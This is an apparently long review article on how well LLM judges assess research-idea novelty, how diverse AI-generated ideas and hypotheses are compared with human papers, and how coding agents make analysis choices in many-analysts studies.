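### Language models as judges of novelty

Expert reviews and searches take hours per idea, so developers of research agents usually use an LLM judge instead. Jain and colleagues found that such judges agree well with people about whether two answers differ. Deciding whether an idea is new is much harder, because it requires comparing the idea with a whole literature.

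In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues tested their agent's ranking method on pairs of ICLR submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. On the proposals from the study, it agreed with the experts' overall scores only 53.3% of the time. Part of the drop reflects disagreement among the experts, but a developer who had checked the method only on finished papers would have been far too confident in it.

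*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem systematically, using a benchmark that Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, released in October 2026. The benchmark starts from the public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A language model extracted the passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with the model's output in 47 of 50 cases.

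From these passages, Sternlicht and colleagues selected two groups of papers:

- The high-novelty group has 154 accepted papers that reviewers rated in the top 10% of their research area. Most reviewers of each paper praised its originality and none disputed it.
- The lower-novelty group has 145 rejected papers from the bottom 10%. Most reviewers of each paper disputed its originality and none praised it.

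The judges saw only the abstracts, from which a model had removed experimental results so that they read like ideas.

A third group consists of 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only the name of a research area and an instruction to generate a novel idea, with no access to the literature. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each idea was less novel than the high-novelty paper they paired it with. Ai2's announcement, *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, calls these assumptions "weak labels" because nobody verified them one by one. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, without knowing where the ideas came from. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

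### How the set-up changes the verdict

The benchmark tests six models as judges, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. In one format, the judge decides whether a single idea is novel enough for a top conference. In the other, it chooses the more novel of two ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues then changed one feature of the set-up at a time.

A sentence about reviewers had the largest effect. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the human idea over the generated one under three prompts, with ties counted as errors.

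| Prompt | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Detailed criteria for novelty | 77.9% |
| Short prompt: conference reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not; pick the novel one | 93.5% |
| Same short prompt without the mention of reviewers | 40.9% |

Removing the mention of reviewers lowered accuracy by 52.6 percentage points. Giving half credit for ties raises the resulting accuracy to 45.8%, still below the 50% expected by chance.

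This instability doesn't depend on whether the labels are right. Both short prompts concern the same pairs, so a 52.6-point difference in accuracy means the judge's verdicts must differ on at least 52.6% of them. They actually differed on 55.8%. When the two prompts lead the judge to choose different ideas from the same pair, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is more novel.

The 93.5% may also overstate how well GPT-5.4 judges novelty. According to the prompt, conference reviewers judged one of the ideas novel, but no reviewer saw the generated idea. GPT-5.4 can therefore score well by recognising which idea came from a real paper. Sternlicht and colleagues reduced stylistic clues by converting every idea into a short plan with only a purpose and a mechanism. Accuracy under this prompt remained high, but ideas from real papers may still differ in content, for example by being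 more specific.

When the judges assessed human ideas one at a time, removing the warnings against trivial novelty raised GPT-5.4's score by 10.0 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. On pairs with a generated idea, all six judges did worse without the warnings, probably because generated ideas often string together known methods, which the judges had been warned to discount.

Results on human papers also failed to predict which judge would be stable. On pairs of human ideas, dropping the mention of reviewers lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7. A developer who tested both on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier judge, even though its performance collapsed on AI-generated ideas.

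### Literature searches and extra reasoning

One remedy is to let the judge read related work. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five relevant abstracts for each idea, some models improved by up to 16 points and others did not improve. They then inspected ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict from GPT-5.4 into a wrong one, and found errors in both directions.

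Sometimes the judge matched each part of a novel idea to a different abstract and rejected the whole as a combination of known parts. Without the abstracts, it had identified the same parts as familiar but still rated the combination as new. In other cases, the judge had correctly rejected a generated idea as unoriginal from its own knowledge, then rated it as novel because none of the five abstracts contained it. The prompt probably encouraged this second error by defining novelty in relation to the papers provided.

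A more thorough search didn't solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unlimited web searches and a large reasoning budget. It scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 did when given the five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two systems built to judge novelty scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt. Reducing reasoning effort usually made little difference for the five original judges that allowed it, and sometimes helped.

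The direction of the errors varies as well. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that models tend to avoid calling an idea "not novel" and look for some novelty even when there is none. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) notes that a model's verdicts on that benchmark's 1,381 ideas can differ substantially from the experts' even when its reasons sound human. But when Sternlicht and colleagues ran the two specialised systems on GPT-5.4, one rarely recognised novel ideas and the other rarely recognised ideas that weren't novel. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score therefore wouldn't correct the bias.

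These errors affect claims that one research agent is more original than another. Sternlicht and colleagues had judges compare ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with those from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5 won 38.3% of the comparisons under the detailed prompt and 66.9% under the prompt that mentions reviewers. Ties didn't count as wins, so the 38.3% doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.5 won more often. But a developer could still report a clear advantage or none by choosing between the prompts.

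### Does rated novelty show originality?

The 2024 study established, for its setting, that experts who didn't know the source rated the AI proposals as more novel. People who cite it as evidence that AI ideas are original also assume that such ratings track originality. The execution study and the overlooked precursors weaken that assumption, because reviewers changed their scores when they saw results and gave credit for methods that already existed.

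Unfamiliar phrasing is one explanation for the higher ratings. The AI proposals in the execution study had titles such as "Empathetic Cascading Networks" and "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting", while one of the human proposals was called "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge". Reviewers who had never seen a term like "semantic pivot" may have assumed the method was new too. After the experiments, one reviewer noted that Empathetic Cascading Networks did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

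Si and colleagues rewrote every proposal in the same style, and experts couldn't tell which ones were AI-generated, so reviewers are unlikely to have favoured AI proposals because they recognised them. But the rewriting was meant to preserve content, so invented names probably survived it, and a name can impress a reviewer who doesn't suspect that a model invented it. The AI proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones. A direct test would replace the invented names with plain descriptions, equalise the lengths and repeat the ratings.

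Another objection is that the human writers didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study. On average, the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on, which is close to their median. The agent submitted the ideas it ranked highest from about 200 distinct ideas per topic. The study therefore compared ordinary human ideas with the model's best, so it can't show that models have more original ideas than experts do at their best.

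The handicap doesn't explain the execution results, though. The human ideas in that test came from the same pool of quickly written proposals, yet their novelty scores held up while the AI ideas' scores fell. Better human ideas would probably have widened the difference.

The Ai2 benchmark, by contrast, favors the human ideas. Its high-novelty papers are among the most original at a major conference, while the generated ideas came from a single attempt by a model that couldn't consult the literature. The professor's 30 choices therefore don't show that people are generally more original than models. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same time and access to papers, and let both select from many ideas.

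The most important objection today is that the models are old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may well have more original ideas. Some evidence comes from a later model, but it concerns the choice of a research question rather than a method. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, took recent computer-science studies, gave GPT-5.5 the papers that had inspired each one, and had it write five research questions per study. Two experts then compared the best of the five with the question the real study had pursued, without knowing which was which.

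The experts judged 50 such pairs on how non-obvious the questions were. One expert preferred the human question in 78% of pairs and GPT-5.5's in 14%, while the other preferred the human question in 56% and GPT-5.5's in 38%. Two LLM judges more often preferred GPT-5.5's question, choosing it in 82% and 52% of pairs. The experts said many of the generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the source papers.

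The human questions again had an advantage, because they came from papers that were among the most cited in their fields, and a language model had reconstructed them with access to the papers' contributions. The two experts agreed on only 60% of the pairs. The result therefore gives more support to the claim that LLM judges overrate generated questions than to the claim that GPT-5.5's questions are worse than a typical researcher's.

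Embeddings didn't detect the narrowness either. The human questions were slightly closer to the source papers than GPT-5.5's were (0.61 versus 0.59 similarity when there was one source paper). A measure like Tang and Yang's, which treats distance from the starting papers as novelty, would therefore have rated GPT-5.5's questions as more novel. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked an LLM judge whether each question stayed too close to one source, its scores matched the experts' complaint. On a 0–3 scale of narrowness, GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the human ones 0.47. An LLM judge can apparently detect a fault when the prompt names it, even if its general novelty ratings don't reflect that fault.

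Automated judges are also poorly suited to measuring whether newer models are more original. Sternlicht and colleagues replaced the generated ideas in their benchmark with ideas from other models, and found that those from GPT-5 reduced the judges' accuracy about as much as those from the newer GPT-5.4. The two models may be equally original, or the judges may be unable to tell them apart. Only four of the professor's 30 pairs contained an idea from GPT-5.4, too few to determine which explanation is right. A higher score for a future model would be just as ambiguous, because the model could have become more original or only better at sounding original. Finding out which would still require searching for precursors and running the experiments.

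## How much ground large sets of AI-generated ideas cover

Thousands of researchers can each get a reasonable idea from a model and still end up working on much the same problems. Judging each idea separately can't reveal this overlap. Three large studies from 2026 compare sets of AI-generated work with human papers, each at a different stage of research. Tang and Yang examined proposals for new projects; Bao, Wu and colleagues examined hypotheses for a question someone had already chosen; and the website alphaXiv examined finished papers.

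### Four measures of exploration

Tang and Yang, who collected the "Poly" proposals, drew 11,520 sets of five papers from 155 research areas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They gave the titles and abstracts in each set to five research-agent frameworks. The simplest sends a model one prompt, and the others add literature searches, rounds of self-criticism or a discussion between agents playing roles such as postdoc and PhD student. The newest version of the paper analyses 219,655 ideas from five models, while an earlier version had 37,802.

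Breadth measures diversity as the mean cosine distance between pairs of ideas in the same research area. Exploration distance is how far an idea lies from the average of its five starting papers. The human papers used for comparison are later ones that cite at least one of those five. For the third measure, Tang and Yang took the most frequent 10% of keywords in a field's papers from the following year and counted how many appeared in the AI ideas and how many in the later human papers.

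The fourth measure is a proxy for impact, since nobody can cite an idea that never became a paper. A human paper *p* with *c* citations gets the score

$$s_p = \log(1+c_p) - \overline{\log(1+c)}$$

where the last term is the average over the other papers from the same area and year. An AI idea gets the average score of the 20 human papers closest to it.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
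| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Next-year keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation proxy | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas scored lower than the human papers on all four measures. Mathematics was a partial exception. Its AI ideas were about as broad as the human papers and did about as well on the citation proxy, but they stayed closer to the starting papers and covered fewer keywords. Literature searches moved the ideas further from the starting papers but did little to improve the other scores. In engineering and the natural sciences, the models almost always kept the existing question and varied the method, but they proposed new questions much more often in sociology and business.

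The citation result is the weakest of the four. Tang and Yang describe the AI score as 21.3% lower, but the scores are logarithms measured from an average, so their ratio means little. The difference of 0.105 corresponds to about 10% fewer citations (*e*^−0.105 = 0.90). The formula gives an average paper a score of zero, so the AI ideas sit among papers that are cited more than average. Oddly, the averages for the five frameworks, which run from 0.411 to 0.427, are all above the pooled average of 0.387. They suggest a gap nearer 0.07 than 0.105. The proxy also predicts little. When Tang and Yang tested it on human papers, the correlation between a paper's citations and its neighbours' was only 0.166, so the neighbours explain less than 3% of the variation.

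Citation counts reflect fashion as well as quality. A crowded topic has many authors to cite each other, so an excellent idea in a neglected area would score badly. The keyword measure has a similar bias because it rewards predicting what other researchers will work on next year. Someone who wants a field to explore neglected topics might even count low coverage in a tool's favour, though low breadth is harder to excuse.

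### Five papers and a template

The comparison of distances is biased against the models. The single-prompt framework required them to propose an idea "grounded in the literature above", whereas the human papers only had to cite one of the five starting papers. A paper on traffic may cite a paper on satellites only for its statistical method. Passing citations like this make the human research look more exploratory than it is.

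The human authors also wrote later, when they could see where the field was heading. Tang and Yang reply that the models' training data probably included later papers, so the true gaps may be larger than the measured ones. This effect may be small, though, because a model instructed to build on five particular papers is unlikely to draw much on the rest of its training data.

Breadth is a fairer comparison because the human papers used for it need no link to the starting papers. Shared starting papers among the AI ideas can't explain the whole gap. Each area and year had 20 sets of five papers, and the four open models produced up to 20 ideas from each set, so about 5% of pairs of AI ideas began from the same set. Even if the two ideas in each of those pairs were identical, with a distance of zero, the remaining pairs would average only 0.582, still below the human average of 0.599.

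Blending the starting papers could explain more. An idea that combines five papers tends to fall between them, and so closer to the middle of the area than most of the five. Human authors also build on earlier work, but they choose it themselves and usually read far more than five abstracts.

The shared format could also matter, because every framework required a pitch with a hypothesis and a plan. Tang and Yang embedded only the research question and method, which should remove headings and most of the sales language but can't supply details missing from the pitch. A real abstract names the alloy, the hospital or the survey year, and these details make papers' embeddings less similar. Some of the 0.045 difference in breadth may therefore come from the pitches' lack of detail.

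Four of the five models were small open ones with between 8 and 35 billion parameters, and they accounted for 99% of the runs. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was stronger but worked only on papers from 2022. Its ideas closed the gap with the human papers on the citation proxy (0.472 against 0.464), but they still spread over a narrower region and covered fewer of the next year's keywords than the human papers did. A cleaner test would give specialists the same five abstracts and instructions as the models.

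### Hypotheses for a question already chosen

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, used research questions that people had chosen. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, all posted after 2023. A language model extracted the hypotheses from each preprint, along with the puzzle its authors set out to solve and some factual background. One puzzle was why small group loans, in which every member is liable if one defaults, have higher repayment rates than individual loans to similar borrowers. The preprint's authors hypothesized that group members monitor and pressure each other.

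Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. To keep the models from seeing the authors' answer, Bao and colleagues discarded any background containing a sentence too similar to it. They sent each author the five AI hypotheses that differed most from one another. About 6% of those invited took part, and these 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. They resembled those who did not take part in age, output, citations and past use of AI, though they may have been more curious about AI.

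Of the 26 models, 19 answered directly, five were reasoning models that work through a problem at length first, and two were agents that also searched the web. The models that answered directly gave similar hypotheses, much as the hivemind study would predict. Reasoning models differed more from each other, and in the latest version of the paper they match the human authors in diversity. An earlier version called that comparison inconclusive, so the result is better read as finding no difference than as proving the two groups equally diverse.

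The measure of spread is also rough. Bao and colleagues subtracted the puzzle's position in embedding space from that of each hypothesis, so that the topic wouldn't count. They then compressed the results to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but distorts longer distances. Reasoning models also ranked above the others when they used a second technique. The reasoning models dated from 2024 and 2025 and came from only two companies, so something about those companies' models besides reasoning may have contributed to the result.

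### The shortage of null hypotheses

People seldom propose null hypotheses, and every model in the study by Bao and colleagues proposed them even less often, including the reasoning models and the agents that could search the web. A null hypothesis predicts that something has no effect, or that two things are unrelated or don't differ. Researchers often state one only as a formality, for a statistical test to reject, but here the term means a real prediction, such as that immigration does not weaken support for the welfare state.

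A model can spread its hypotheses as widely as people do and still almost never consider that the answer is "no effect". Diversity scores can easily miss this, because an embedding would probably place a prediction and its negation close together.

The most likely cause is the scarcity of null results in the published record. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 articles from more than 150 political science journals. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts, while over 90% highlighted significant ones. Researchers often leave null results unpublished, so the papers a model is trained on contain few of them, and even fewer studies designed to find one. This explanation fits the evidence but remains an inference, because nobody has trained the same model on a literature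 that includes the missing null results.

The comparison with people has two weaknesses. First, the human hypotheses came from finished papers, so some predictions of no difference may have been written after the researchers found none. The models produced their hypotheses without data. Second, many puzzles presuppose an effect. For example, asking why group loans have higher repayment rates assumes that they do. Human authors faced the same puzzles but could add a null hypothesis about a side question. The models were asked to solve the puzzle, so there was less reason for their answers to include one.

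Bao and colleagues used a classifier to detect null hypotheses from wording such as "no effect". It was 99.5% accurate on examples written by a language model, but it may be less accurate on real papers. Classifier errors alone could explain this result only if the classifier missed far more null hypotheses from models than from people.

### What scientists chose

The scientists scored each AI hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt it. Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings with that person's own average so that generous and harsh raters wouldn't distort the result. Each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness to adopt the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

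Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated them as less novel. Raising the cosine similarity by 0.1 lowered the novelty rating by about 0.3 but increased willingness to adopt by 0.13 points, even when the three quality ratings stayed the same.

This matters for diversity because researchers don't pursue everything a model suggests. If they pick the probable and familiar ideas from a varied list, their projects will vary less than the list did. But the raters had already finished the study. A hypothesis like theirs may have appealed to them because their data supported it, and the probability rating may not have fully captured that confidence. Researchers choosing a new project might be more adventurous.

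Willingness to adopt AI ideas varied by field and status. Scientists with more citations were less willing, especially in social science, even though they rated the ideas' quality about the same as their juniors did. Social scientists rated AI ideas lowest for novelty, feasibility and probability. The ratings don't show whether the AI hypotheses were better or worse than the human ones, because the scientists didn't rate human hypotheses under the same conditions. The scientists also saw five deliberately different suggestions, a more varied set than an ordinary user would get.

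### How well automated judges agreed

LLM judges predicted these ratings poorly. Bao and colleagues tested three judges, including one that searched the literature, and none produced scores that correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The judges' scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale. Asking them to use the extremes barely helped, and giving them a scientist's persona helped only a little.

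When Bao and colleagues used the judges' scores to pick the more novel of two hypotheses, the pick matched the scientist's in 30% to 43% of pairs. Those figures are probably below 50% because tied scores can't match either preference. When asked directly which hypothesis was more novel, the same judges agreed with the scientist in 53% to 61% of pairs. In the latest version of the paper, Bao and colleagues also report that LLM judges favour AI hypotheses on novelty, as Sinhahajari and colleagues found for research questions.

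A small open model did better after Bao and colleagues trained it on the scientists' ratings. It picked the more novel hypothesis in 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science. By comparison, two reviewers of the same conference submissions agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time. The comparison is loose because the reviewers were scoring whole papers, but the model's accuracy does show that scientists' ratings contain a pattern a model can learn. Bao and colleagues point out that this pattern reflects current taste, and that expert communities change their criteria as a field develops. A research agent that used such a model to filter its ideas would apply the old criteria until someone retrained the model.

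### Null claims since ChatGPT

Bao and colleagues looked for the same shortage in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science published from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It then rose in both fields, and more in medicine, where researchers use AI more. The spread of medical papers in embedding space grew and then shrank.

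The timing is suggestive, but two fields are too few to establish that AI caused the change. A simpler explanation than a change in research design is that models may drop sentences about outcomes that showed no effect when authors ask them to shorten an abstract.

To explore what a lasting shortage would do, Bao and colleagues built a simulation in which study *i* of question *j* reports

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \theta_j + B_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

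Here θ is the true effect, *B* is a bias that all the studies share, and ε is the error in one study. AI lets the field run more studies, which averages out independent errors but not the shared bias or the errors that studies have in common because they used the same tools. If each study's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of ten studies has a variance of 0.28 and the average of a hundred has 0.21, and adding more studies can't bring it below 0.2. Extra studies therefore help a young field much more than a mature one.

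Missing null results add a further error, which is largest for small effects. If a field never sees estimates below zero, the average of the remaining estimates is too high by 0.80 standard deviations when the true effect is zero, but by only 0.06 when the true effect is two standard deviations. In Bao and colleagues' simulation, a score for the field's net knowledge is 0.76 when AI doesn't suppress null results and 0.47 when it does. However, they chose how strongly AI suppresses null results, so the scores follow from that assumption and can't confirm it.

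### Nine hundred agents in 35 laboratories

The models in both studies produced only proposals. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026 led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, agents produced finished papers. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 936 agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks, with code and data, and reviewed each other's work. The 35 laboratories involved were real, and their human staff set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

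Two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human preprints without knowing which were which. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the averages, out of 10, in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

| Quality | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
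| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The novelty gap between the human papers and the agents' studies is only 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, but it is much larger when measured by the share that introduced something new. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), that share was 89% for the human papers and 20% for the agents' studies. The bunching that Bao and colleagues saw in LLM judges' scores could explain why the gap in scores is so small. The percentages depend on what counts as new, and a careful replication can be valuable without introducing anything new.

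The high marks for rigour also need checking against the code. Báo Mới reports that when the organisers followed up important objections by rerunning the code and comparing the data, the main conclusion reversed in 77 of 156 cases. These were disputed cases, so the proportion isn't an error rate for all 936 studies, but the reversals suggest that a judge who only reads a paper can miss serious problems.

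The agents tended to pick familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. The set-up may explain some of this, since people had chosen the general topics and, as Maier notes, most experiments used open language models with at most 14 billion parameters. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude, so the results may reflect one company's models more than AI agents in general.

According to iXBT's report, the agents treated negative results as equal to positive ones and published failed experiments and refuted hypotheses. This is consistent with the shortage of null hypotheses, because an agent can honestly report that an experiment found no effect without having thought of that possibility beforehand.

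### Why the studies disagree about diversity

Tang and Yang found AI ideas less diverse than human papers, while Bao and colleagues found reasoning models' ideas about as diverse as those of human authors. Model quality may not fully explain the difference. Most of Tang and Yang's models were small, but they also tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in Bao and colleagues' study, and its ideas were still less diverse than the human papers.

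The choice of question probably explains more. Bao and colleagues gave every model a puzzle that a person had chosen, and removed the puzzle's position from the measure. Tang and Yang let the models choose what to work on within an area, and their measure of breadth includes that choice. Few of the AI ideas asked a question that wasn't already in the starting papers, and this shortage of new questions could lower breadth even if the models answered each question in as many ways as people do.

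Suppose the average distance between two ideas is 0.4 if they address the same question and 0.7 if they address different questions. Suppose also that human papers in an area are spread evenly over 100 questions, and AI ideas over ten. Then 1% of human pairs share a question, for a mean distance of 0.697, and 10% of AI pairs do, for a mean of 0.67. The AI set is less diverse overall, but its answers to any one question vary as much as the human answers, so a study that supplied the question would find no difference.

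If this explanation is right, the same reasoning models should match people when they are given a puzzle and do worse than people when they have to find one. Neither team has tested this. The alphaXiv experiment can't confirm or rule it out, because people had already picked the topics and the papers were scored one at a time.

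## How coding agents analyse the same data

A researcher with a question and a dataset must still make dozens of choices, such as which years to include, how to measure each variable and which regression to run. Many-analysts studies show how much these choices matter by giving many teams the same data and hypothesis. In 2026, several groups repeated such studies with coding agents in place of the teams. The question is fixed in these studies, so any narrowness must come from the analysis.

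### The human baselines

The immigration question comes from a study by Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022), who asked 73 teams to test whether immigration lowers public support for social policy. All the teams had the same survey data, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

The other baseline comes from finance, where Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses on 720 million trades in a European stock-index future. One hypothesis, for example, was that the market had become neither more nor less efficient. Estimates varied between teams by about as much as the ordinary statistical uncertainty within one team's analysis. Menkveld and colleagues call this variation between teams "nonstandard error", because the standard error that researchers report leaves it out.

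Some of this variation reflects reasonable disagreement and some reflects mistakes. An agent that varies less than people do could be missing good options or avoiding bad ones, so readers need to consider the spread of results together with the choices behind it.

### Claude Code and Codex on the immigration question

Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on Breznau's question. Every run began with the same instructions and no memory of earlier runs. The agent planned the study, wrote and ran the code, and stated a conclusion without human help. For comparison, they drew 20 of the 73 human teams at random.

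Claude Code produced an average of 52.9 specifications per run, Codex 17.9 and the human teams 15.9. The totals varied widely between runs. Claude Code's ranged from 14 to 107, and three Codex runs stopped after two specifications.

Codex's specifications were much more uniform than those of Claude Code or the human teams. The typical pair of Codex specifications had a Jaccard similarity (the share of listed choices that two specifications have in common) of 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams is therefore true only of the number of specifications.

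The agents' specifications were also fairly conventional. The median similarity between a Codex specification and a human one was 0.45, about the same as between specifications from two human teams. For Claude Code, the median similarity to human specifications was lower, at 0.38.

An overall score also hides which choices vary. The table shows the share of teams or runs that made each choice in at least one specification.

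| Choice | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and year effects together | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Multilevel model of countries and years | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Same 13 countries as an earlier study | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Eastern European countries included | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All available countries | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 2016 survey wave included | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Code varied its type of regression, using ordinary least squares and logit (a model for yes-or-no outcomes) in 70% of runs each. Codex used ordinary least squares in 95% of runs and never used logit. Both agents seldom analysed countries outside a familiar set of rich ones. An agent can therefore vary more than people do on one choice and less on another.

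The country result is only suggestive because, with 20 runs per group, the difference between 50% and 25% is five runs, which could easily be chance. The pattern is more convincing because both agents included Eastern Europe and the full set of countries less often than people did. The choice of countries matters because it was one source of the disagreement among Breznau's teams.

The agents planned some checks that were in none of the human plans. Repeating the analysis with one country left out each time was in 90% of Claude Code's plans and 25% of Codex's. Every plan from both agents included a comparison of different sources of immigration data. But the human plans may have been less detailed, since the human teams ran 1.8 times as many specifications as their plans implied.

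For most outcomes, these differences didn't lead to very different answers. The most common result in all three groups was an estimate that couldn't be distinguished from zero. The clearest exception was a combined scale of support for social policy, where both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of survey items than the human teams did.

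### Fitting a straight line every time

The finance studies found a choice that agents made the same way every time. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave the 164 teams' instructions to an agent built on GPT-5.2 and ran it 158 times. The trading data were confidential, so the model never saw them. It wrote code from a description of the data, and a local computer ran the code and returned any error messages.

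Each hypothesis was about whether something had changed over time. Analysts can estimate such a change by fitting a straight line through the yearly, monthly or daily values, or by averaging the percentage changes from each period to the next. For the two hypotheses that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, all 158 coding-agent runs used a fitted line. Only 35% to 36% of the human teams did, while 58% to 60% averaged percentage changes.

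A separate experiment with another company's models found the same preference. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents six similar hypotheses about SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Their agents could explore the data, which covered ten years in more than 7 billion rows. All 150 fitted a line rather than averaging percentage changes.

Gao and Xiao point out that their instructions may have favoured fitting a line, since they asked for an average yearly change and a test against no change. That can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues gave their agents the same instructions as the human teams, and most of those teams had chosen the other method.

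In this case, the agents' default may be the better choice. Suppose a measure has no trend and alternates daily between 1 and 2. Its daily changes alternate between +100% and −50%, averaging +25%. Compounding that average over a year of trading days gives an enormous increase. Real data fluctuate less, but compounding the average change can still turn noise into an apparent trend.

To compare the effects of such choices, Huang and colleagues matched each human team and AI run to the nearest path in a fixed list of standard analyses, then used the estimate from that path. Some of the standardised human estimates implied falls of more than 100,000% a year, mainly because they were based on daily percentage changes. No AI run produced a comparable estimate. In a blog post also called *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld (2026) jokes that an AI analysis can be recognised by its having "No left tail", meaning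 no extreme negative estimates.

The difference in data cleaning is harder to judge. For market efficiency, 34% of human teams removed or capped extreme values and 24% dropped trades near the opening or closing of the market. No AI run did either of these. But people who have seen strange values have a reason to remove them, and GPT-5.2 had only a description of the data. The result may not apply to agents that can inspect the data.

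The standard list for market efficiency has seven choices, whose options combine into 1,440 possible paths. The agents chose so uniformly that the options selected by at least one AI run combine into only 60 paths, so many of the 158 runs must have been repeats. The human teams between them used every option on the list.

Fewer paths didn't always produce estimates that were closer together. Before standardisation, the middle half of the AI estimates covered a narrower range than the middle half of the human estimates for three hypotheses, the same range for one and a wider range for two. After standardisation, it was narrower for all six. The estimates before standardisation also reflect everything in the code that the list leaves out, including errors. For example, a tenth of the AI runs reported that the share of client trades made as market orders rose by at least 120% a year. A share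 can't more than double every year for long, so those runs probably contain mistakes.

### Dollar volume and share volume

One of Gao and Xiao's hypotheses concerns whether daily trading volume in SPY changed between 2015 and 2024. Volume can mean the number of shares traded or their value in dollars. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, and the 60 that measured it in shares found a decline of about 4.6%.

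Both answers are correct. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by the price, so its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of share volume plus that of the price. The difference between the two answers implies that the price rose by about 10.7% a year, which would nearly triple it in ten years. If daily trading goes from 100 million shares at $200 to 63 million at $580, share volume falls by 37%, but dollar volume rises by more than 80%, from $20 billion to $36.5 billion.

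The better measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the market can absorb a $50 million sale needs dollar volume, while someone studying how often the fund's shares change hands needs the number of shares traded. The hypothesis didn't specify a purpose, so the agents had to choose between the two measures.

This choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. For four of the six hypotheses, the table compares the range of the middle half of all 150 estimates with the range among agents that made the same choice. All figures are in percentage points a year.

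| Hypothesis | Choice that mattered most | Range, all agents | Range, same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or shares | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Market efficiency | Signed or absolute values | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 |
| Volatility | Logarithms or raw values | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | Logarithms or raw values | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 |

Market efficiency is an exception, because no single choice explains most of the disagreement. Many agents measured it by autocorrelation, which is how well one price change predicts the next. Autocorrelation should be close to zero in an efficient market. If it moves from −0.04 to −0.05, its value has fallen but its distance from zero has grown. Among the agents using autocorrelation, those that kept the sign found a median decline of 0.6% a year, and those that dropped it found an increase of 1.6%.

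An agent's choice of method depends partly on its model. Gao and Xiao used two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all the Opus agents used the variance ratio, which compares the size of price movements over long periods with what movements over short periods would imply.

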